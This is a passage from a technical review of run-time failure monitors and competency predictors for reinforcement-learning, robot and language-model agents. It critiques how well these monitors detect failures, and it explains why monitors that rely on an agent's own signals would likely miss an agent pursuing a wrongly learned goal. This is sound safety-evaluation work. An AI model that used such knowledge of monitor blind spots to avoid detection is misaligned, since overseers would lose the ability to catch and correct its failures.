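At run time, MindfuL converts each new image into a mixture of the same topics and runs both predictors. It then calculates which topics influenced the forecasts most and searches the database for similar images. For those images, it shows how often the recogniser was right and which strategies it used, so the operator can compare the forecast with past results. Finally, it writes a short statement in English and recommends either normal operation or a manual override.

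A full update took 1.83 seconds with 10,000 stored images and 1.56 seconds with 1,000. Producing the written statement, which includes searching the database, took about half of that time. A full update is fast enough for a person watching the recogniser, but the pursuer chooses an action every second, so a full forecast would arrive almost two actions late. Converting the image and forecasting performance together took about 0.78 seconds.

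### Performance forecasts with new obstacles

The recogniser was right on 96% of its 48,034 training images, and the performance predictor's forecast of whether it would be right was correct for 98.8% of them. The predictor made about 580 mistakes on these images, compared with 2,083 for a rule that always forecast "right".

Allen then tested both on images with new obstacles and new arrangements. The recogniser's accuracy fell to 69% and the predictor's to about 68%. The predictor did no better than always forecasting "right", which would have scored 69%. Allen's comparison with random guessing, at 50%, makes the predictor look better than it was.

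The predictor could still be useful, depending on which mistakes it made. A confusion matrix shows these by counting each combination of forecast and outcome. Suppose the recogniser is right on 69 of 100 images and wrong on 31. A predictor that flags 15 of the errors and 16 of the right answers makes 68 correct forecasts. Its flags would be useful because the recogniser would be wrong on 48% of the flagged images and only 23% of the others. A predictor that flags one right answer and none of the errors also makes 68 correct forecasts, but it is useless to the operator. The two differ in balanced accuracy, which is 63% for the first and 49% for the second.

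The training data probably explains much of the drop. The predictor was trained on the same images as the recogniser, which got only 4% of them wrong, and was then used to predict errors on images where the recogniser was wrong 31% of the time. Mistakes that remain after training may also differ from those that new obstacles cause. Engineers can reduce this problem by training the predictor on runs kept out of the agent's training, preferably under several kinds of changed conditions.

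### Strategy forecasts

MindfuL correctly predicted the recogniser's strategy for 30,561 of 48,000 images, or 64%. Choosing among the 11 strategies at random would score 9%. Always naming the most common strategy would score higher, by an amount that depends on how evenly the images are spread across the strategies. Allen does not state whether the 48,000 images were new, and their number is close to the size of the training set, so 64% may be too high an estimate for new conditions.

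Using fewer strategies raised the predictor's score, which reached 73% with six groups. Allen estimates that merging the strategies it most often confused, leaving four, would raise the score to about 85%. Some of this gain is automatic because confusing two merged strategies no longer counts as an error. Using fewer strategies also makes the forecasts less informative, and Allen kept the 11 strategies because people could understand more of them.

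### The programme's four measures

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a later version of BAE Systems' work. The network estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving vehicle, which had to manoeuvre if an obstacle was within 8 metres. The team generated 80,000 images in conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. In this version, the topic model also learned from records of performance and strategy, which should help it find conditions that affect the network, not just those that change how the images look.

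They report results on the measures used in the DARPA programme:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How well the system identifies the conditions that control competency | Over 95% |
| Correctness | How often it forecasts the strategy correctly | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for the likely mix of strategies |
| Fidelity | How well its performance estimates match actual performance | 80% with a few broad combinations of conditions, 99% with full detail |
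| Reliability | How often the agent meets the operator's requirements | No figure given |

Measuring coverage requires knowing which conditions control competency. In a simulator, engineers know which conditions they varied, but a high score does not reflect the effects of those they held constant. The 100% target for correctness is also easier to reach than it looks, because a system can correctly report that the network uses one strategy in 70% of dark scenes and another in 30% without being able to predict which it will use in the next dark scene.

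Planer and Sierchio measured fidelity with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome:

*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the forecast probability of success in run *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. Suppose a predictor gives three runs success probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and only the first succeeds. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.64 and 0.09, and the Brier score is about 0.247. Forecasting 0.5 every time would give 0.25, so the confident mistake on the second run cancels almost all the benefit of the other two forecasts.

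The Brier score, for which lower is better, is best on average when the forecast matches the true probability of success. If an agent has a 70% chance of success, forecasting 0.7 gives an average score of 0.21, while forecasting either 0.5 or 0.9 gives 0.25. AUROC would not detect an exaggeration like 0.9, because it depends only on how the forecasts are ranked. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) name both as suitable measures for programs that forecast whether an AI system will succeed.

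Planer and Sierchio do not explain how they turned the Brier score into a percentage. If fidelity is 1 minus the Brier score, then 80% corresponds to a score of 0.20 and 99% to 0.01. A predictor that ignores conditions and always forecasts the agent's overall success rate, *s*, has a Brier score of *s*(1 − *s*). Its fidelity would be about 80% for an agent that succeeds 72% of the time, and about 99% for one that succeeds 99% of the time. The fidelity figures are therefore hard to interpret without the network's success rate.

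Reliability measures the agent together with its safeguards. An operator might require that in sunny weather the network detect 99% of obstacles in time to avoid them. The system recognises that it is sunny and estimates how likely the network is to overestimate the distance to a close obstacle. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) also have an evaluator set the standard, and calculate the probability that the agent will exceed it. A system can raise its reliability by turning down difficult tasks, so its reliability should be reported with the share of tasks it accepts.

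It is doubtful that these scores apply to new conditions. Planer and Sierchio do not mention withholding any type of weather or obstacle from training. If they tested on the other half of the images, both halves probably contained rain, snow, dusk and night, and perhaps almost identical frames from the same drive. A better test would train the network, the topic model and the predictors without any snow images, make forecasts for snow, and then repeat this for each of the other conditions.

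### When the strategy does not fit the conditions

The strategy records could also help detect when the network is using the wrong strategy. After the network processes an image, its activations show which strategy it used. Planer and Sierchio propose comparing this with the strategy it normally uses in the same conditions. If the network usually uses strategy 1 in the dark, and the records show strategy 8 only in sunshine, then using strategy 8 in the dark is probably a mistake. Similarly, if the records contain DARPA's example rule that a car drives slowly on dirt roads, an operator should be concerned when the car drives fast on one.

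This mismatch signal could reveal a fault in familiar conditions without requiring examples of failure, but it could also raise many false alarms. Suppose the strategy forecast is right for 90% of ordinary images, and the network fails on 4% of them. Mismatches on the other 10% would raise alarms, and even if those included every failure, six in ten would be false.

A better rule is to raise an alarm only when the strategy is rare for the conditions. Suppose that in 1,000 dark images the network used strategy 1 in 900, strategy 3 in 97 and strategy 8 in 3. A monitor that flags strategies used in fewer than 1% of dark images would flag strategy 8 but not strategy 3. Planer and Sierchio report no test of the signal. To test it, they could compare failure rates with and without a mismatch under the same conditions.

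Planer and Sierchio suggest extending the idea to reinforcement learning, where the strategy takes longer to recognise. The pursuer's L-shaped manoeuvre, for instance, may look like another kind of approach until the pursuer turns. The signal might have flagged the StarCraft II agent when its Banshees turned away from the command centre. It would probably have missed the CoinRun agent, because that agent was running to the right as it usually did.

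### Which conditions influenced the forecast

MindfuL uses Shapley values to show operators why a forecast is low. In game theory, these values divide a group's winnings among its members. MindfuL uses them to divide the difference between the present forecast and the average forecast among the topics.

For example, a predictor might use only two conditions, darkness and a nearby building, and forecast a 90% chance of success on average. Its forecast is 70% given only that the scene is dark, 85% given only that a building is near, and 50% given both. Darkness lowers the forecast by 20 points when added first and by 35 when added second, so its Shapley value is the average, −27.5. The building lowers it by 5 points when added first and by 20 when added second, so its Shapley value is −12.5. The two values add up to the full drop of 40 points.

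With more conditions, the calculation averages over every order in which they could be added:

φⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every group *S* of conditions that leaves out condition *j*. Here |*S*| is the number of conditions in the group, *p* is the total number of conditions, and *v*(*S*) is the forecast when only the conditions in *S* are known. For 20 topics, calculating each value requires summing over 524,288 groups, so software usually estimates it. Allen used a method called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

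The values made some sense for one strategy, which Allen's team named "shadow detection". Two topics prominent in dark images counted against it, and topics linked to close buildings and a concrete barrier counted in its favour. A third topic in its favour had no meaning people could recognise.

The performance predictor's result was more worrying because its most influential input was the recogniser's own estimate that the way was blocked. The other values varied little between topics. The forecasts may therefore have relied more on the recogniser's confidence than on the conditions, and an agent's confidence is often misleading in new conditions.

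Allen also ranked the inputs by how much they reduced Gini impurity in a random forest, a collection of decision trees. The top two inputs were the same as in the SHAP ranking, which Allen takes as support for SHAP. But the two methods can agree and still be wrong about causes, because they describe models trained on the same records. For example, if every night drive passed the same wall, both methods might rank the wall as important even though darkness caused the failures.

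*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes between explaining an agent's results and explaining an estimate of those results. A feature can affect the estimate without affecting what the agent does. Sequeira and colleagues used SHAP to link measures such as confidence to elements of the task. They call those elements "mostly responsible" for the agent's behaviour, but Shapley values alone cannot establish that they are.

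The topic proportions in a scene must add up to 100%, so one can't rise without another falling. A calculation that varies each topic separately can therefore include mixtures that no image could produce. To test whether darkness causes failures, an engineer should darken the simulated scene, keep everything else the same and run the agent again.

### Forecasts for untested conditions

Some newer predictors are designed to forecast beyond the conditions on record. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a policy's return on the task it trained on and its return on another task:

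Δ*J*(π*ₓ*, *x*′) = |*J*(π*ₓ*, *x*) − *J*(π*ₓ*, *x*′)|

Here π*ₓ* is the policy trained on task *x*, *x*′ is the other task and *J* is the expected return. The method estimates returns on tasks not yet used for training with a Gaussian process, which fits a curve through the measured results and becomes less certain further from them. It then chooses the next training task using the optimistic end of the range of likely returns, though an operator worried about failure would want the pessimistic end.

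Measurement layouts instead estimate an agent's abilities and compare them with the demands of a task. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) did this for 68 agents in a set of tasks based on animal cognition, separating navigation from eyesight. In a simple version, the probability of success is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

If an agent's navigation range is 20 metres, we can predict that it will usually fail to reach a goal much further away, even if nobody has tested that distance. This assumes that an agent is always less likely to succeed at harder tasks. Tešić and colleagues consider a predictor unrealistic if it expects an agent to succeed at low and high demands but fail in between. But reinforcement-learning agents can be that erratic, and the Amidar agents failed an easier version of the game they were trained on.

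Tešić and colleagues applied the approach to a contest in which teams of agents played 51 scenarios they had not trained on. The best entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that did not require cooperation. An organiser who looked only at total scores could have picked one of these entries for a task that required cooperation. To show that the forecasts work for new scenarios, researchers must withhold those scenarios from the predictor as well as from the agents.

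Other predictors learn from the agent's training log, which records the starting conditions and outcome of each training run. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) trained a classifier called Indago on such a log. In a parking task, for instance, it predicts failure from the car's starting position and heading, the target space and the spaces already occupied. Indago generates only conditions that follow the same rules as those in training, so its tests did not include conditions that break those rules.

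Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, tested Indago's classifier and four other predictors under more unusual conditions. They compared these with their own method, DreamTest, which uses the log to learn how the agent and its surroundings change from step to step. DreamTest then simulates several runs from each starting condition and averages the predicted risk. The tests used the parking agent, a humanoid that must stay upright, and a car that steers by camera. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling failures from successes:

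| Conditions | Indago's classifier | Best of the five simpler predictors | DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, as in training | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Parking, new target spaces | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Parking, starts outside the training range | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid, as in training | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Humanoid, 20% most unusual torso heights | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Humanoid, 5% most unusual torso heights | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
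| Driving, as in training | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Driving, 20% most winding tracks | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The two changed parking tests are the most informative because their conditions were missing from the training data. The humanoid and driving tests used the most extreme cases from a random pool, so the predictors' training data probably included some similar ones. DreamTest performed well on starting positions outside the training range, but on new target spaces it did little better than guessing, and Indago's classifier did worse than guessing.

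Even where prediction worked well, it would produce many false alarms. For starting positions outside the range, DreamTest's precision averaged about 20% across the possible thresholds, compared with 8% for the best simpler predictor. On average, about four in five of the runs DreamTest flagged would have succeeded.

Xu and colleagues also found that training logs do not reliably show when the finished agent will fail. When they reran logged conditions with the final parking and humanoid agents, about 60% of the recorded failures became successes, partly because the agents had improved since those runs and partly because some outcomes vary by chance. For the humanoid, almost as many recorded successes became failures, so its overall failure rate barely changed, although many of the conditions in which it failed were different.

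DreamTest's training data contained extra copies of failures, so an operator can't read a score of 0.4 as a 40% chance of failure. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), a follow-up to Indago, treats the score from Indago's classifier as an estimated probability of failure. Anyone who uses such an estimate should first compare it with the outcomes of new runs, for example by calculating its Brier score.

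Checking forecasts against the performance of physical robots takes many trials. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) used more than 500 to check forecasts for two imitation-trained robot-arm policies under twelve changed conditions. Each policy had a little over 20 trials per condition, and with 20 trials a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way.

Starting conditions also matter more for some tasks than others. Xu and colleagues tested a version of DreamTest that predicted failure directly from the starting conditions, without simulating the run. Average precision dropped only from 0.210 to 0.205 for the humanoid, probably because its initial posture largely determines whether it falls. It dropped from 0.393 to 0.177 for the driving agent, whose chance of staying on the road depends much more on what happens after it sets off.

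## Predicting failure from the agent's own signals during a run

A monitor can update a failure forecast at every step of a run, using signals the agent produces, such as its value estimates, activations and planned actions. A forecast based only on the starting conditions can't account for anything that happens later. An ideal signal would change when the agent is about to fail but not when it is handling unfamiliar conditions successfully.

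### Disagreement among several agents

One way to get such a signal is to train an ensemble, which is a group of agents that learn the same task from different random initial weights. The agents should agree in situations that training covered well, and may disagree elsewhere. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested whether an ensemble can prevent accidents or at least predict them.

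Their first tests used a five-by-five grid containing a goal and one square of lava. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for touching the lava, and either one ended the run. The team trained deep Q-networks on a limited number of grids and tested them on new ones. Even after training on 1,000 grids, an agent controlled by a single network walked into the lava in some new grids.

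Averaging the value estimates of nine networks made these catastrophes rarer. In one grid, one of the networks would have moved the agent left into the lava, but the average was highest for a safe move. Adding a "blocker", a classifier that learned from recorded moves which ones led straight into lava, also helped. If the blocker rates the agent's preferred move as too dangerous, it checks the next-best move, and the run ends if no move passes. With more than 100 training grids, though, agents with only a blocker solved fewer new grids than the plain network, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe moves.

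In a simplified version of CoinRun where lava was the only hazard, ensembles did not fall into the lava significantly less often than single agents. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, trained five agents on between 10 and 200 levels and combined them by majority vote or by averaging their preferences. In the grid, a wrong move takes effect at once, but a fatal jump in CoinRun takes about five steps to land, and the agent can't change course in the air. The group suspects that combining agents also makes their movements less coherent from one step to the next.

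Kenton and colleagues then used the same five agents to decide when to call for help, with this score:

*U* = αμ + βσ

Here μ is the mean of the five agents' value estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are adjustable weights. Suppose α is −1 and β is 1, so that low or conflicting estimates raise the score. If all five agents value a state at 2, *U* is −2. If their estimates are 5, 5, 4, −2 and −2, the mean is still 2, but the standard deviation is 3.3 and *U* rises to 1.3.

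Including the standard deviation improved predictions of a fall one step ahead on 1,000 new levels, at least for agents trained on only 10 levels. It helped less when predicting ten steps ahead or when agents had trained on more levels. A one-step warning is of little use in CoinRun because the agent is already in the air and it is too late to act. The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so these tests provide no evidence about larger changes.

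### Learning from recorded failures

Disagreement is only an indirect sign of failure. A more direct approach is to record many runs, label how each one ended, and train a classifier to recognise the runs that are heading for failure. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, do this for reinforcement-learning agents that estimate the value of every available action. The method has five steps, shown here with the numbers for Cart-Pole:

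1. Run the agent from random starting positions and label each run as safe or unsafe. The team recorded 2,200 runs, of which 215 were unsafe.
2. Group the states by the agent's value estimates, as STARLA does. This reduced 424,962 states to 1,659 groups.
3. Describe each run by a list of ones and zeros that records which groups it visited.
4. Train a random forest on the lists and labels. The average of its trees' predictions is the estimated probability of failure.
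5. During a new run, update the list and the estimate at every step, and raise an alarm when the upper end of a confidence interval reaches 50%.

The interval is:

*p̄* ± 1.96σ/√*m*

Here, *p̄* and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the *m* trees' predictions. If 100 trees give a mean of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the upper end is 0.45 + 0.059, or about 0.51, which triggers an alarm. Zolfagharian and colleagues treat the upper end as a limit that the true probability has only a 2.5% chance of exceeding. But using 10,000 trees would make the interval ten times narrower without any new data about the agent, so the upper end is better treated as an adjustable setting that makes alarms come earlier.

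The team tested SMARLA on 1,000 new runs of each of three tasks. The third was a simulated motorway, where a failure is a collision:

| Task | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right | Average steps left before failure | Fewest steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 99% | 74 | 57 |
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 90% | 104 | 67 |
| Motorway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 47% | 3 | 1 |

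The long warnings in Mountain Car and Cart-Pole are partly due to how predictable these tasks are. In their standard versions, nothing is random after the start, and the agents always choose the same action in the same state, so the starting position determines the outcome. On the motorway, the agent can observe other vehicles only within a limited range, and a car outside that range may cause the collision. Recording how often the agent visited each group, rather than only whether it did, improved accuracy late in the motorway runs but raised false alarms to 67.

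An engineer can reduce false alarms by accepting shorter warnings. When the team required the lower end of the interval to pass 50%, false alarms in Cart-Pole fell from 11 to zero, but the average warning shrank from 104 steps to 83 and the shortest from 67 to 8.

SMARLA's test runs came from the same environments as its training runs. In changed conditions, the agent might visit groups of states that are missing from the training data, and SMARLA ignores those groups. The value estimates could also cause the classifier to make wrong predictions, because they stayed high in the altered Amidar games even when the agents played badly.

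### Unfamiliar observations and uncertain plans

Many recent monitors, including FIPER, Sentinel and EqC (described below), are for robot policies trained by imitation, which learn to copy recorded demonstrations instead of learning from rewards. These policies have no critic to provide value estimates, but they do plan ahead. A typical policy generates a sequence of future actions, carries out the first few and then plans again. Each plan starts from random noise, so a monitor can generate many plans for the same moment and compare them.

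Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, introduced FIPER, which raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain. To measure unfamiliarity, they train one network to reproduce the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, on observations from successful runs. The two networks' outputs nearly match on familiar observations, so a large difference indicates an unfamiliar one. Both networks receive their input from the policy's image encoder, so this difference reflects changes in the features the policy uses to choose actions.

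FIPER measures uncertainty by the entropy of the planned actions, because a wide range of actions doesn't always mean that the policy is unsure. Suppose half of the plans move the robot's hand 10 centimetres to the left of an obstacle and half move it 10 centimetres to the right, and both routes work. If the plans were instead spread evenly from 17 centimetres left to 17 centimetres right, many of them would hit the obstacle. The standard deviation would be almost the same, but the entropy would be much higher. If we divide the space into ten equal bins, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, for two tight clusters and ln 10, or 2.30, for an even spread.

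FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and compares the totals with thresholds based on successful runs. Römer and colleagues set these thresholds using 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones. The tasks included stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. The team changed the sizes, shapes or positions of objects to cause failures. Average scores were higher in failed runs under familiar conditions than in successful runs under unfamiliar ones, a distinction that a detector of unfamiliar conditions can't make.

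The average balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier method. The team also tried an "or" rule, which raises an alarm when either score is too high:

| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm, as a share of maximum run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% | 0.78 | 30% |
| Or | Separate for each moment | 100% | 95% | 0.53 | 2% |
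| And | Varying band, calibrated on whole runs | 72% | 16% | 0.78 | 47% |
| Or | Constant, calibrated on whole runs | 93% | 57% | 0.68 | 20% |

With the same type of threshold, replacing "and" with "or" makes the monitor flag nearly every run, so it becomes almost useless. A more cautious threshold makes "or" usable, and Römer and colleagues suggest it for cases where a missed failure could injure someone.

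These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the window length and threshold type that worked best in the same tests that produced them. The best results came from using a separate threshold for each moment, and FIPER's guarantee against false alarms doesn't apply to those thresholds.

### Erratic plans and stalled tasks

Sentinel raises an alarm when either of its two monitors does. In the Stanford doctoral thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) explains that one monitor detects erratic behaviour and the other detects a robot that moves steadily but isn't accomplishing its task.

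STAC, the monitor for erratic behaviour, checks whether successive plans agree. Suppose a policy plans 16 steps ahead, carries out eight and plans again. The old and new plans then overlap for eight steps. STAC generates many versions of each plan and measures how much the old and new distributions differ over those eight steps. If 90% of the old plans pass an obstacle on the left, the difference is small when 85% of the new plans also do and large when only 20% do. STAC adds up these differences from the start of the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95% of successful runs stayed below.

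The other monitor is a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images or video. It receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and classifies the run as normal or failing. The tests used GPT-4o, which took 14 seconds on average to answer, and newer models may do better. Agia argues that the delay is acceptable because a stalled task rarely needs urgent action. The model needs video because, when given only a single image, it classified every successful run in one test as a failure.

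In a simulated task where two robots close a box, STAC caught 99% of the failures and flagged 6% of the successful runs. It caught only 44% of failures when the policy failed in a consistent way, for example by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. Using both monitors together raised this to 93% but also raised the false-alarm rate by seven percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and flagged one of ten successes. Ten failures are too few to establish a high detection rate, because a monitor that misses a quarter of failures would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time.

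The "or" rule, which raises an alarm when either monitor does, works for Sentinel because each monitor seldom flags a successful run and catches failures that the other misses. Each of FIPER's two scores, used alone, raises false alarms much more often.

On a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, Agia reports a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC, but Römer and colleagues measured 71% in their comparison, using data from the same project. They replaced the running total with a sliding window, which may explain part of the difference. They also found that running totals detect many failed runs mainly by their length, because a failed run often continues until time runs out. Allen's commitment measure for the pursuer had the same weakness.

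### Judging a monitor by how runs end

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) argue in *EqC* that a monitor should be judged only against whether the run fails. They count every successful run as one that needed no alarm, however strange its conditions were. In their view, novelty detectors interrupt robots that are coping well with new scenes, and miss failures in ordinary scenes caused by a slipping grip, a blocked camera or accumulated small errors.

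EqC, short for Equilibrium Energy Control, is both a way of training a robot policy and a monitor for it. The policy starts with a random plan and improves it in ten steps. At each step, it changes the plan in the direction that most increases a learned function called the energy, *E*. Training on demonstrations sets how quickly the energy should rise between a random plan and a good one. The monitor checks whether the energy actually rises that way:

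*U* = (1/*K*) Σ |*r*ₖ|, where *r*ₖ = (*E*(*x̂*) − *E*(*x*ₖ)) / ‖*x̂* − *x*₀‖² − *C*(τₖ)

*x*₀ is the random plan, *x*ₖ is the plan after *k* steps, *x̂* is the final plan and *K* is the number of steps. The fraction is the energy still to be gained, scaled by the squared distance between the random and final plans. *C*(τₖ) is the amount that should remain when the plan is a share τₖ of the way to its final form. With the settings used in the tests, *C* is 1.6 at the halfway point. If the measured amount there is 1.1, *r*ₖ is −0.5, and this step contributes 0.5 to the average. An alarm requires several high scores in a row.

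Zhang and colleagues tested EqC on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and on seven kinds of change that the policy had not trained on, including new camera angles, lighting and starting poses. They compared it with Diff-DAgger, which adds noise to the planned actions and measures how well the policy can remove it. The π₀ in the table is an existing robot policy, which the team also retrained with their method:

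| Policy | Monitor | AUROC | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original π₀ | Diff-DAgger | 0.843 | 61.3% | 10.2% |
| π₀ retrained with EqC | Diff-DAgger | 0.889 | 72.8% | 8.8% |
| π₀ retrained with EqC | EqC | 0.924 | 77.9% | 8.5% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same policy. About three in ten of that policy's runs failed, so roughly four in five of EqC's alarms were correct.

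The test conditions were new to the policy, but the team set the alarm threshold using 1,203 labelled runs that covered all eight sets of these conditions. An engineer facing a ninth kind of change would have no such runs for setting the threshold.

Pooling the eight sets also makes the AUROC harder to interpret. The retrained policy succeeded in 94% of runs under the original conditions but in only 39% with new starting poses. Given the success rates that Zhang and colleagues report for all eight sets, a score that only identified each run's conditions would reach an AUROC of about 0.73. EqC's AUROC of 0.924 shows that its score contains more information than that, but it may overstate how well the score separates successful runs from failed ones under the same conditions.

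### Hard tasks and failing runs

This problem is greater for language-model agents, which perform tasks with many steps, such as repairing software or shopping on a website. Developers now train many of these agents partly by reinforcement learning. Predicting failure partway through a run could save a lot of computing time.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict failure from the activations of three small language models. In a text game about crafting objects, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 after one round. In a shopping task, one probe started at 0.59 and reached 0.90 by the third round. The team always tested the probes on tasks absent from their training data, but these tasks came from the same game or shop.

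Ruan and colleagues used the probes to stop runs early. With thresholds meant to let 90% of successful runs finish, this cut the text that the agents generated by up to 60%. Activations were more useful than outward behaviour such as error messages and run length. In one comparison, with a target of 95%, a monitor using only behaviour cut the text by 10%, while the probe cut it by 42%.

A probe could achieve such scores by recognising hard tasks, without detecting that a particular run is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software repairs that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent succeeded nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor that gives every attempt at a task the same risk, 10% for the easy repair and 90% for the hard one, has an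 AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten attempts get the same risk.

AUROC compares failed runs with successful ones in pairs, so the overall figure is a weighted average:

*A* = *wA*ₛₐₘₑ + (1 − *w*)*A*_different

*A*_same covers pairs of runs by the same agent on the same task, *A*_different covers all other pairs, and *w* is the share of same-task pairs. In the collections of runs the team studied, *w* was below 0.07%, so the published figures depended almost entirely on comparisons between different tasks or agents.

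In one collection of 80,036 runs, predicting failure from only the failure rate for each combination of task and agent gave an overall AUROC of 0.945. A monitor that analysed the runs themselves scored only 0.54 on pairs of runs on the same task after five turns, and 0.65 after 20. In another collection, which used a single larger model, same-task scores stayed around 0.50 for the first 20 turns. Probes on activations were also weak early in a run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) similarly finds that measures of uncertainty separate failed runs from successful ones mainly near the end.

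Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated that stopping runs early would be worthwhile only with a same-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. Using the predictions to choose which tasks to attempt worked better. Ruan and colleagues' probes could be better than these monitors at detecting failing runs. The team could test this because it recorded eight attempts at every task in the crafting game.

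The same check would be useful for other agents. An operator with a good performance map already knows which conditions are difficult. A run-time monitor adds information only if it can distinguish failed runs from successful ones under the same conditions.

### How early an alarm has to come

A warning is useful only if it comes while someone can still prevent the failure, and the last chance to do so may come well before the failure itself. In CoinRun, the last chance is the jump. On SMARLA's motorway, an alarm one step before a collision may leave no time to brake.

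Römer and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both report how much of the maximum run length remained when the alarm went off. These figures can make a late alarm look early. If a robot drops a block out of reach a quarter of the way through a run, the run may continue until time is up. An alarm at 30% then appears to leave 70% of the run, even though it came after the mistake that caused the failure. Agia acknowledges that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and isn't designed to predict them.

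Römer and colleagues propose a measure that combines accuracy with speed by giving partial credit for late alarms. Catching a failure at 30% of the maximum run length earns 0.7 points instead of 1. FIPER scored 0.65 on average, only 0.15 more than a monitor would score by flagging every run at the first step.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies another robot policy, recommends choosing thresholds on separate data and measuring false alarms, missed failures and usable lead time. In a simulator, researchers can test whether the lead time is usable by restoring a failed run to the moment of the alarm, giving control to a more capable policy, and recording how often it succeeds.

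### What each monitor needs

The choice of monitor depends largely on which data an engineer can collect and how much access they have to the policy:

| Monitor | Type of policy in the tests | What it uses during a run | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement (Kenton and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | Value estimates from five agents | Five trained agents, and labelled runs to set the weights and threshold |
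| SMARLA | Reinforcement learning | The value of each available action | Labelled successes and failures |
| FIPER | Imitation | The policy's encoded observations and many sampled plans | Successful runs only |
| Sentinel | Imitation | Many sampled plans, and video | Successful runs and a description of the task |
| EqC | Imitation | The policy's energy function | A policy trained with EqC, and labelled runs to set the threshold |
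| Probes (Ruan and colleagues) | Language model | Activations | Labelled successes and failures |

Good agents rarely fail, so examples of failure are hard to collect. SMARLA learned from about 200 to 280 failures per task. Uesato and colleagues' simulated humanoid fell once in 110,000 runs, so collecting 200 falls by random sampling would take about 22 million runs. On a real robot, each failure may also damage something. Even so, *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains on both successful and failed runs to estimate the risk of a proposed action before the robot carries it out.

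Monitors that need only successful runs avoid this cost, but engineers still need some failures to find out how many the monitor catches.

Zolfagharian and colleagues call SMARLA a "black-box" method because it doesn't use the network's weights or activations. It still needs the value of every action, which the maker of a finished product may not provide. Of all these monitors, only Sentinel's video model can work without access to the policy.

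FIPER and STAC may also be hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because they compare many plans generated for the same moment. The pursuer and many similar agents choose one action at a time, and always choose the same one in the same state. Römer and colleagues leave reinforcement learning for future work.

### Confidence in the wrong goal

An agent that has learned the wrong goal, such as the CoinRun agent that runs skilfully past the coin to the end of the level, may trigger almost none of these alarms. No one seems to have tested these monitors on that agent, so this prediction is inferred from their designs.

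Five agents trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end would probably all learn to run right, so their value estimates would agree. If SMARLA's recorded failures came from such levels, they would include no missed coins. The agent's value estimates would also look much as they do in a successful run. If we adapted the robot monitors to this agent, FIPER might register the coin's new position as unfamiliar, but it raises an alarm only when the planned actions are also uncertain, and here they would not be. Each plan would agree with the one before, so it would look consistent to STAC. EqC checks plans against what the policy learned from demonstrations, and if every demonstration had ended at the right-hand wall, running there would look normal.

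All of these signals depend on what the agent learned, including its mistaken goal. Sentinel's video model instead compares the agent's behaviour with a written description of the task. If the description includes collecting the coin, the model could detect that the agent has run past it, though only after the mistake. If the description is only "finish the level", the model may make the same mistake as the agent.

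## Forecasting outcomes by simulating the agent ahead of time

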